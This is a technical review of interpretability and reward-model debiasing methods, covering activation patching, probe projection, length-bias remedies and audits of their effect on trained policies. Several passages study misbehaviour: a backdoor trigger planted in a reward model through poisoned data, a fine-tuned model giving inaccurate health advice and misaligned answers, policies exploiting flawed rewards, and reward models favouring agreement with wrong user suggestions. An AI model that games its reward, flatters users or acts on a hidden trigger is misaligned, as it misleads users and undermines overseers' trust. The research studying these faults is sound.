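Patching one direction within an activation while leaving the rest unchanged can activate a dormant pathway, which has no effect on the output in normal runs. Suppose an activation has two parts, u and v. The value of u depends on whether the subject is singular or plural, but it doesn't affect later layers. The value of v is always zero in normal runs, but changing it would affect later layers. A researcher patches the direction (1, 1), which mixes the two. Copying the component along this direction from a run with activation (1, 0) into a run with activation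 (0, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5). Because v is now 0.5, the output changes, and the model appears to use this direction to represent grammatical number, even though it doesn't in normal runs. Lin and Liu describe a similar result from Makelov and colleagues, in which patching the apparently correct direction changed the behaviour as expected, but so did activating a direction at right angles to it.

Patching one component at a time can also miss interactions. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, analyse a component A whose output feeds a component B. When a researcher patches A, B recomputes its output. When a researcher patches B, A keeps its normal value. Some combinations of the two therefore never occur. For example, suppose that A normally outputs a = 0, that B computes b = 2a, and that the model's output is

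y = a + b + k · a · (b − 2a)

where k is unknown. Patching A to 1 makes b equal to 2, so y = 3. Patching B to 1 leaves a at 0, so y = 1. Neither result depends on k. If the researcher sets a = 1 and b = 0 together, y = 1 − 2k, which reveals it. The value of k matters because raising b by one unit adds 1 to the output when a = 0, but 1 + k when a = 1.

Kadu and colleagues tested the missing combinations on a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, a group of attention heads that helps the model complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. In the median run, changing an upstream head altered a downstream head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size. Measurements of single heads in this circuit therefore held up well when an upstream head changed, though Kadu and colleagues treat the result as exploratory. In their idealised analysis, which allows interactions up to the third degree,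 single patches can't detect 30% of the space of possible mechanisms when there are two components, and 71% when there are five.

### How a badly built probe damages a reward model

Researchers can also remove a direction from an activation. Given a probe direction p of length 1, projection replaces the activation h with

h − (p · h) p

which leaves nothing of h along p. If the behaviour then changes, the removed direction affected it. Barez and colleagues warn that such erasure may leave some of the concept behind or remove other concepts along with it.

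A small example shows how confounding in the data leads to the second fault. Suppose an activation has a length part h₁ and a quality part h₂, and that the reward is simply h₂. The reward model ignores length, but an analyst suspects otherwise. The analyst collects long and short answers and takes the difference between their average activations as the probe. The long answers also happen to be better. They exceed the short ones by 1 in h₁ and by 0.8 in h₂, so the probe points along (1, 0.8). After projection, the reward is

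h₂ − 0.8 · (h₁ + 0.8h₂) / 1.64 ≈ 0.61h₂ − 0.49h₁

A unit of quality now adds only 0.61 to the reward, and a unit of length subtracts 0.49. The reward originally had no length bias, so the attempt to remove one introduced a penalty on length.

An analyst who makes only the most obvious check, comparing the average scores of long and short answers, will wrongly conclude that the correction worked. Long answers originally scored 0.8 higher. After projection, the difference is 0.61 × 0.8 − 0.49 × 1, which is zero up to rounding. It must be zero because projection removes exactly the direction in which the two averages differ.

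This is why researchers try to build probes from pairs that match in everything except the attribute. If the long and short answers had the same quality, the probe would point along (1, 0), and projecting that direction out would leave the reward at h₂. Small mismatches do limited harm. If the quality difference were 0.1 instead of 0.8, the reward would be about 0.99h₂ − 0.10h₁.

The unmatched probe does no better when the length bias is real. If the reward were h₂ + 0.5h₁, the matched probe would reduce it to h₂, as intended, but the unmatched probe would give about 0.37h₂ − 0.29h₁.

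### Projection in five reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues built matched probes for one older reward model, based on DeBERTa, and four newer ones. They had a language model solve a set of school maths problems 100 times each, and kept one correct and one incorrect solution for each problem. The same model then wrote a longer version of the correct solution. The short correct solutions averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the long correct ones 477. The length probe is the difference between the average final-layer activations for the long and short correct solutions.

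The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, before and after projection.

| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
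| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

DeBERTa favours long solutions so strongly that it appears accurate when the correct solution is long. Projecting out the length direction lowers its accuracy to slightly below chance. The four newer models favour short solutions and lose 7.5 to 25 points of accuracy when the correct solution is long. Removing the length direction recovers most of the loss for three of them, but the improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B is not statistically significant.

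The matching is good but imperfect. Both correct solutions answer the same question and should reach the same result, but the instructions for the long version required more explanation and context. The added text may contain mistakes or clutter, which a reward model could penalise for good reason. Rewriting twice, as RATE does, would have been a useful check.

The newer models penalise long correct solutions, yet their scores correlate positively with length on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of varied prompts. Projection increased that correlation for AllenAI-Llama-8B from 0.37 to 0.44, so an analyst who relied on the correlation would conclude that the correction had made the bias worse. The correlation may be positive because longer answers in the benchmark are better, or because these models penalise length in maths and favour it elsewhere.

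For hedging, the matching is nearly exact because the added words come from a template. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points, with losses ranging from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. After projection, no model lost more than 1.8 points. The probe also seems to detect more than this one phrase. When projection changed which RewardBench 2 response a model preferred, GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred responses as more uncertain, at 3.29 out of 10 compared with 2.40.

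Projection also reduced preferences for answers in a particular position on a list, although some models hardly changed. Agreement with the user was harder to remove. On questions that a reward model could otherwise get right, it still preferred the user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time, depending on the model. Removing the direction for agreement often reduced agreement with correct suggestions too. In the worst case, AllenAI-Llama-8B's acceptance of correct suggestions on maths questions fell from 96% to 28%, while its acceptance of wrong ones rose from 76% to 89%. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement shares a direction with useful signals in these models. If so, better-matched pairs would not help, because the overlap is in the reward model, not the data.

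They also report a bias towards the writing styles of particular language models, but this evidence is only correlational. Scores from all five reward models correlated with how typical a response was of Qwen2.5-7B compared with other models, at 0.18 to 0.37. The responses came from 24 language models of varying ability. Text that resembles a capable model's output may be better, so quality could explain some or all of the correlation.

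For open-ended questions, Fein and colleagues built new length probes from the two longest and two shortest of 64 answers to each prompt, without matching them on quality. They then used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers to new prompts. Projection reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length among answers to the same prompt from 0.10 to 0.04, but as the example above shows, this could happen even if the probe had removed some quality. Comparing the chosen answers is more informative. After projection, four of the five models picked answers that won more than half of length-controlled comparisons with their original picks. AllenAI-Llama-8B's new picks won only 46%, as one would expect if its probe had captured quality as well as length.

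### Selecting by correlation, then intervening

Fein and colleagues' matched probes start from a deliberate change in length and find the direction that changes with it. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida start from neurons that correlate with length in existing answers. Their method has three steps:

1. Run a reward model on 500 benchmark examples and correlate each neuron's activation with five features of the response: its length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text, and the share of its words that also occur in the prompt.
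2. For each feature, select the neurons with the most positive and most negative correlations. The number selected depends on performance on the same 500 examples.
3. When scoring new responses, fix the selected neurons at their median activations.

The intervention fixes the activations of 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a small reward model, and 0.085% of those in the larger FsfairX. Because this is an intervention, any resulting change in the score is an effect of the selected neurons. However, the selection is observational, so a neuron that is more active for long answers may be responding to thoroughness or to the difficulty of the question rather than to length.

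Shinoda and colleagues interpret the new score difference as a controlled direct effect, with the selected neurons as the mediator held fixed. Holding these neurons fixed is equivalent to holding length fixed only if they carry all the information about length that affects the score, and no information about anything else that should affect it. A correlation between the neurons and length does not establish either condition.

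The intervention weakened GRM's preference for length but not FsfairX's. When GRM chose the best and worst of five responses, the best was the longer of the two 54.9% of the time before the intervention and 51.7% afterwards. For FsfairX the figure barely changed, from 63.2% to 63.4%, which Shinoda and colleagues attribute to the smaller number of edited neurons. Yet a Llama model trained on FsfairX's edited preferences had a length-controlled win rate of 39.5%, compared with 37.8% for one trained on the original preferences. A weaker preference for length can't explain that gain. Fixing the same number of randomly chosen neurons would show how much any small disturbance changes the results, and scoring pairs that differ only in length would show whether the selected neurons are related to length.

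*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applies the same steps, in the same order, to autoencoder features. It studies changes that reverse a reward model's preference between two responses without affecting which one is better. The changes are paraphrases, added phrases such as "This response is helpful and safe for general users", and a trigger word that one model had learned to respond to from poisoned training data. The researchers ranked features by how much their average activation rose after the change, then suppressed the highest-ranked ones.

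A classifier using autoencoder features distinguished paraphrased pairs from original ones with 92% to 95% accuracy on a harmlessness dataset. But GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, so the features may partly reflect its style. Comparing paraphrases that reversed the preference with those that didn't would separate the effect of style from that of preference instability.

Suppressing the features restored 95% of the preferences that the trigger word had reversed, kept 96% of the original ones and hardly affected accuracy on RewardBench 2. This is strong evidence that the trigger acted through those features. Suppression worked much less well against paraphrases. In Skywork-Qwen3-4B, it restored 44% of the reversed preferences but lost 23% of the original ones, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 83.0% to 59.6%. The test set contained only pairs that the model had judged correctly before the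 paraphrase and wrongly after it, so even replacing the model's preferences with coin flips would restore half of them. Partial recovery therefore doesn't show that the researchers found the right features.

*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), from OpenAI, compares two ways of choosing features. One test model had learned to give inaccurate health information and had begun to misbehave on other topics too. The simpler way selects the features whose activations differ most between this model and a well-behaved one, but fine-tuning can change many activations unrelated to the misbehaviour.

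Their alternative, attribution, estimates what would happen to a particular completion if a feature were set to its average value:

attribution = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the feature's direction, a is the activation on the prompt, and ā is the average activation over many prompts. The gradient g describes how small changes in the activation affect the model's loss, which is lower when the completion is more probable. A large attribution means the feature is active and makes the completion more likely.

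Dupre la Tour and Mossing sampled good and bad completions of the same prompts and selected the 100 features whose attributions differed most. Since both completions follow the same prompt, a and ā each have the same value for both, and only the gradient differs. A feature therefore can't rank highly just because it is active on prompts that tend to produce bad completions. The formula is still a linear approximation, and it can fail where the gradient changes quickly or is close to zero.

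They then tested both sets of features by steering the models with them. Compared with the other set, more of the features chosen by attribution could make the misaligned model behave better or the well-behaved one behave worse, and their average effect was larger. The same was true in a second case, a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs inappropriately. They also reported the typical effect of random features as a baseline.

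The strongest feature in both cases was one that Dupre la Tour and Mossing call "provocative". Adding it to well-behaved models increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. This shows that the feature can cause such behaviour, but not that fine-tuning produced the misbehaviour through it. Joshi and colleagues likewise write that steering identifies a handle for controlling a concept, but that claims about how the model represents the concept need further assumptions.

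### How much identification a useful tool needs

Lin and Liu want any paper that makes a causal claim about model internals to name its identification strategy, list its assumptions, test at least one of them and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. They audited ten papers and found that none had a section on identification assumptions. Five supported causal claims with a validation measure, such as how faithfully a proposed circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, without stating the assumptions needed for that measure to support a causal claim. Lin and Liu also report that none of a further sample of 30 papers had such a section, but the people who coded those papers worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so this is weak evidence about the main texts.

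In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take about half of them to mean more than the evidence supported. They attribute this more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings. The word "encodes", for instance, can mean either that a probe can decode a concept or that the model uses it.

The pragmatic reply is that a tool can be useful before anyone has identified its mechanism. Joshi and colleagues attribute this view to Nanda and colleagues, who argue that researchers should choose measurable tasks that bear on a practical goal and judge methods by their results. Fein and colleagues similarly defend projection as a first-order correction that developers can deploy even if it doesn't fully resolve a bias. A developer who wants a reward model to stop penalising long maths solutions has good reason to use projection, because it improved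 accuracy for most models in a test on matched solutions, and the average drop in RewardBench 2 score was under one percentage point.

Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a test is informative only if it rules out explanations that would fail elsewhere. Fein and colleagues' own work gives this some support. They built new length probes for open-ended questions because the quality of the correction depends on the data used to build the probe. This suggests that researchers can't find a single "length direction" once and remove it everywhere.

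The pragmatic approach also requires a test that could reveal the harm. The projection along (1, 0.8) would pass a test that compared the average scores of long and short answers, but fail one that compared answers of equal quality and different lengths. A developer can run the second test without a full causal account of the reward model, but needs to know that quality is a likely confounder.

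## What happens when a corrected reward is used for training

A policy trained on a reward model moves towards whatever the model scores highly, including kinds of answer that were rare or absent in the preference data. Training therefore tests the causal claim that changing an answer to raise its score makes it better. Suppose that 300-word answers in the data are usually better than 100-word ones, and that a reward model has learned to score length. It will predict preferences well on similar data. But a policy trained on it may learn to write 900-word answers, which score higher still, although nobody has judged an answer of that length and the extra words add nothing.

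In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in simulated control tasks by learning reward functions from preferences between recorded behaviours. The learned rewards predicted new preferences with very little error, but policies trained on them performed poorly. Training drove the policies into situations where the learned reward was high and the true reward was low. Irrelevant features that correlated with relevant ones made this worse, as did noise in the preferences.

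Tien and colleagues could compute the true reward because they had written the simulation, and Loghmani could also compute it when testing DeconfoundLM. Developers of chat assistants can't, so they have to rely on judges and benchmarks.

### Remedies and the graphs they assume

Most remedies change how the reward model learns so that it ignores length or other irrelevant attributes. Each depends on assumptions about how preference labels arise.

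ODIN, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives a reward model two outputs that add up to its prediction. Training pushes one output to correlate with length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. Developers then discard the length output and train the policy on the other. The implied causal graph has arrows from quality and length to the label, and no connection between quality and length.

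Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, aim for counterfactual invariance, which means that changing an irrelevant attribute would leave the reward unchanged. In their graph, the attribute has its own arrow into the label, because human judges are biased. They consider it very hard to produce a 50-word counterpart of a 100-word response, so they enforce something weaker, namely that scores should have the same distribution at every length. They sort responses into bins by length and minimise

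−E[log σ(R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l))] + λ · Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′)

The left-hand term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, where y_w is the preferred response and y_l is the rejected one. P_m is the distribution of scores in bin m, and MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) is a distance between distributions that is zero when they match. The sum runs over pairs of bins, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Wang and colleagues say that equal distributions are necessary for invariance but don't guarantee it. They aren't necessary, though, if something causes both length and quality. Suppose the writers' knowledge caused both length and helpfulness in the earlier dataset, where 400 of the 500 long responses were helpful but only 100 of the 500 short ones were. A reward model that gives 1 point for helpfulness and ignores length is invariant to length, but it averages 0.8 on long responses and 0.2 on short ones,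 so the penalty would push it away from the right answer. ODIN's zero-correlation requirement has the same fault. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, keep ODIN's length output but let the prompt determine how much it counts, since some prompts call for a long answer.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, don't need to name the irrelevant attributes at all. In their graph, the label can depend on how well each response suits the prompt and on "artifacts", which are properties of the responses that have nothing to do with the prompt. To separate the two, Liu and colleagues shuffle the dataset and add responses written for other prompts, labelling the new pairs by rule:

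- A response written for the prompt beats one written for another prompt.
- Two responses written for other prompts tie.

The rule assumes that even a rejected response suits its own prompt better than a random response does. In about 60% of the original 700,000 pairs, the preferred response was the longer one. Shuffling would weaken this link between length and preference, since an off-topic response is as likely to be long as an on-topic one. In the final set of 2.4 million pairs, preferred responses were shorter on average than rejected ones. This is probably because Liu and colleagues kept only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model got clearly wrong, and in those pairs it would often have favoured a long, off-topic response.

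This graph is weak because it treats everything unrelated to the prompt as irrelevant. A false statement about history is false whatever the user asked, but two off-topic responses count as a tie even if only one is accurate. This might explain why accuracy on the reasoning part of RewardBench, a fixed benchmark of response pairs, fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in maths and coding, which would explain a lack of improvement but not a decline.

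Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, generate pairs that the training data lacks, some with similar content but different lengths and others with similar lengths but different content. This intervention breaks the correlation between length and content, so they don't have to know what caused it, but any side effects of rewriting the responses enter the training data.

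Other methods from 2026 try to specify what should determine the reward. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* divides the model's internal representation of a response into factors that should affect the reward and factors that shouldn't. This requires the two kinds to be separable, and agreement with the user did not seem to be separable in the reward models that Fein and colleagues studied. CROME (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) has a language model list the attributes that ought to make an answer good, then builds training pairs around them, so it relies on that list being correct.

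### Results on benchmarks and on trained policies

The win rates in this table are length-controlled and measured on AlpacaEval. The figures for Wang, Kim and CROME come from the survey by Lamparth and colleagues.

| Remedy | Without → with the remedy | Measured on |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN, as retrained by Liu and colleagues | Win rate 33.5% → 48.3% | Trained policy |
| Shuffled pairs (RRM) | Win rate 33.5% → 52.5% | Trained policy |
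| Shuffled pairs (RRM) | Accuracy 80.6% → 84.2% | Fixed benchmark (RewardBench) |
| Counterfactual invariance (Wang and colleagues) | Less reliance on irrelevant concepts, more accurate sentiment | Trained policy |
| Matched pairs (Kim and colleagues) | Win rate 19.0% → 37.2% | Trained policy |
| CROME | Win rate 52.4% → 59.9% | Trained policy |

The gains are large, but they can't be used to rank the methods. RRM and CROME both started from the language model Gemma-2-9B-it, yet CROME's policy trained on an uncorrected reward did about as well as RRM's policy trained on a corrected one.

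In Liu and colleagues' comparison, ODIN's total and direct effects on the judge's verdicts went in opposite directions. ODIN shortened the policy's answers from 2,416 characters to 1,559 and lowered its ordinary win rate from 41.1% to 37.1% (the total effect), but it raised the win rate at equal length (the direct effect). RRM raised both win rates.

Some results failed to replicate elsewhere. When Bu and colleagues trained an ODIN policy on WebGPT, it won 28% of comparisons with the uncorrected policy and lost 31%. Kim and colleagues found that ODIN lowered the length-controlled win rate from 19.0% to 12.2%, but their ODIN policy also ended up worse than it was before training, so the run itself may have failed. Wang and colleagues also tried applying their penalty separately to preferred and rejected responses, which reduced sentiment accuracy on film reviews by up to 21 points.

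### What subtracting a coefficient removes

Lamparth and colleagues ask what anyone can conclude from such a correction before training a policy. They begin with the audit distribution, the fixed set of prompts and responses on which a developer measures the reward model's bias. Let φ₁, …, φ_K be measurable features of a response, such as its length, its stated confidence and its agreement with the user. Fitting the reward to these features by least squares gives

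R(x, y) = g₁φ₁(x, y) + … + g_Kφ_K(x, y) + remainder

The coefficient g₁ is the reward model's linear reliance on φ₁. If φ₁ is length, the standard correction is

R′(x, y) = R(x, y) − g₁φ₁(x, y)

Statisticians call this partialling out. If the developer repeats the regression on the same audit data, the coefficient for length will be exactly zero and the others will be unchanged. The way the correction is calculated guarantees that it will pass this test.

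What it has removed is an association. Suppose the reward model scores correctness and nothing else, that the developer has no measure of correctness, and that each additional unit of length in the audit data goes with 0.5 more units of correctness. The regression then gives length a coefficient of 0.5, and the corrected reward is

R′ = correctness − 0.5 · length

Length had no causal effect on the original reward, but the correction added a penalty on length, just as projecting out the unmatched probe did.

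The coefficient also depends on which responses are in the audit. If a reward model's scores rise with length up to 300 words and then fall, the coefficient is positive in an audit of short answers and negative in an audit of long ones. Lamparth and colleagues simulated a similar curved reward. With one audit set, the correction lowered the trained policy's true reward by 0.10. When they changed only the average of the targeted feature in the audit set, the correction raised the true reward by 0.14.

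### One audit, four outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing two policies, one trained on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. They check whether the true reward rose and whether the average of any other irrelevant feature changed.

| True reward | Other irrelevant features unchanged | At least one changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
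| Stays the same | No effect | Bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution |

Their main theorem is that no score computed on the audit distribution can always distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. This applies to ranking accuracy, correlations with length and any combination of such measures, even if the developer knows the true reward of every audited response.

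The proof uses four cases with identical audits. The three features can be called length, confidence and correctness. The true reward is correctness, and the reward model's score is the sum of all three. In the audit data the features are independent and have equal variance, so the correction subtracts length and leaves confidence plus correctness.

Only the reference policy differs between the cases. If its features follow a normal distribution, the earlier formula for how training changes an attribute W simplifies to

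E_π*[W] − E_ref[W] = Cov_ref(W, R) / β

Subtracting length from the reward therefore changes the average of W by −Cov_ref(W, length) / β. With β = 1 and features of variance 1, the four cases are:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with correctness | Change in confidence | Change in correctness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
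| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The correlations belong to the reference policy, and the audit responses came from somewhere else, so nothing in the audit can reveal them.

The definition of "bias substitution" counts either an increase or a decrease in another bias, although the name suggests that the policy starts to exploit a different one. A length correction that also made a policy less flattering would therefore be a contaminated success. In the proof's example, confidence falls. It would rise when a developer stops rewarding length only if the reference policy's longer answers were the less confident ones. That is plausible, since language models can hedge at length when they are unsure.

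The theorem is about guarantees, and audits can still be informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise and then optimised policies against them. The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and the outcome was 0.75 when the reward model selected among sampled answers and 0.61 when the policy was trained with reinforcement learning. An audit can be more informative if its responses come from the reference policy, because the developer can then weight each response by e^(R/β) to estimate what training would do. This estimate becomes unreliable if training favours responses that the reference policy rarely produces.

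Accuracy also does not measure the scale of the rewards. Halving every reward leaves all rankings unchanged, but the policy trains as if the penalty β were twice as large. Subtracting a feature usually changes the spread of the scores, so a correction may alter the policy partly by weakening or strengthening the training as a whole.

A companion theorem shows that measurements on the two trained policies are enough to classify the outcome. This is true almost by definition, since the categories refer only to changes in the average features and the average true reward. The theorem's practical use is in identifying what developers should measure, though they still need a stand-in for the true reward and have to choose which features to track. Averages can also hide changes. For example, a policy that became more confident when wrong and less confident when right could have the same average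 confidence as before.

### A length penalty in training

Lamparth and colleagues tested whether substitution occurs in practice by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on scores from a Skywork reward model. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They subtracted λ points per 100 tokens from each score, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting with four random seeds.

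They then tested the policies on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that each policy answers in its own words while stating its confidence, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean response length, in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 (0.53 to 0.58) | 0.52 (0.47 to 0.57) | 0.41 (0.29 to 0.52) |
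| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The researchers set the penalty themselves, so no common cause can explain why the penalised policies did worse. Reinforcement learning in general does not explain it either, because the policies trained without a penalty had about the same confidence and accuracy as the original model. The length penalty worked as intended, but the strong version also made the policy less accurate on open-ended questions, which a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed.

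Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as bias substitution, in which the penalty discouraged hedging and the policy learned to get reward by sounding confident instead. The evidence for that mechanism is weaker. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.24 without a penalty and by 0.43 with the strong penalty. Only 0.04 of that 0.19 increase comes from higher confidence. The other 0.15 comes from lower accuracy, which a shift towards confident wording doesn't obviously explain. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the reward model's scores depended more on stated confidence after training. They also didn't measure how often the policies refused to answer.

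The run counts as a harmful substitution because the study uses TriviaQA accuracy as the true reward. If the true reward were MMLU accuracy instead, it would be unchanged and the substitution would be neutral.

A milder penalty might avoid the damage. Lamparth and colleagues recommend trying partial corrections when a full one lowers the true reward. If a partial correction does better than none, the full one was too strong. If no partial correction helps, the correction has probably removed something useful. With λ = 4, accuracy was 4 points lower than without a penalty, but the intervals overlap, so four seeds are too few to tell whether the penalty did any harm.

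To help answer the earlier question of whether penalising length would encourage flattery, Lamparth and colleagues' run also measured how often the policies abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it. The rates were 58%, 65% and 60% as the penalty increased, with no significant trend. Abandoning a correct answer is a different kind of sycophancy from endorsing a Reddit poster's conduct, so the question remains open.

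All twelve runs used the same small policy, reward model and set of prompts. They show that a length penalty can cause this kind of harm, but not how often it does.

### Published corrections and the missing measurements

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published length corrections, the smooth curve of reward against length and the probe projection. They used five reward models to select the best of 64 answers to each prompt, with and without the corrections. This method optimises the reward without training a policy, so it is only a rough guide to what training would do.

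On AlpacaEval prompts, picks made with the curve correction won between 48.2% and 51.2% of length-controlled comparisons with the original picks. The corrected picks did significantly worse than even for two reward models and significantly better for two. On school maths problems, the correction reduced the accuracy of AllenAI-Llama-8B's picks from 71.5% to 67.9% and changed the other models' accuracy by less than one point. After correction, all five models' rewards were positively correlated with length among answers to the same maths problem, whereas most of the correlations on AlpacaEval were negative. A curve fitted across prompts can therefore err in opposite directions on different kinds of prompt.

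Projection did better overall. It improved results on AlpacaEval, raised DeBERTa's maths accuracy from 32.8% to 36.4%, and changed the others by at most 0.2 points. But Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure confidence or sycophancy in the chosen answers, so by their own standard these gains could be contaminated successes.

They then surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward biases:

- In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting. For two of these, the evidence comes from the re-tests above.
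- Twelve reported better policies but did not track enough other features to rule out substitution.
- Thirteen did not measure, or did not isolate, the correction's effect on a policy's true reward.

Singhal and colleagues balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses in their data. On RLCD, the correlation between length and reward barely changed, from 0.67 to 0.62, and a simulated judge preferred the resulting policy to the standard one only 44% of the time.

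None of the 30 works reported enough to establish a clean success. The standard is demanding and many of the works predate it, so the corrections may still have worked. In the survey, "true reward" usually means an AI judge's verdict, which may have its own biases. For one model that could follow length instructions, changing only the requested length moved its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval between 23% and 29%.

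Lamparth and colleagues recommend that developers test a correction with at least two reference policies from different model families, using either short training runs or best-of-many selection. Developers should also report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy along with accuracy, they suggest. Passing this test would rule out substitution only among the listed features. In the length-penalty runs, the feature that changed was stated confidence, which none of the surveyed works had measured in a trained policy.
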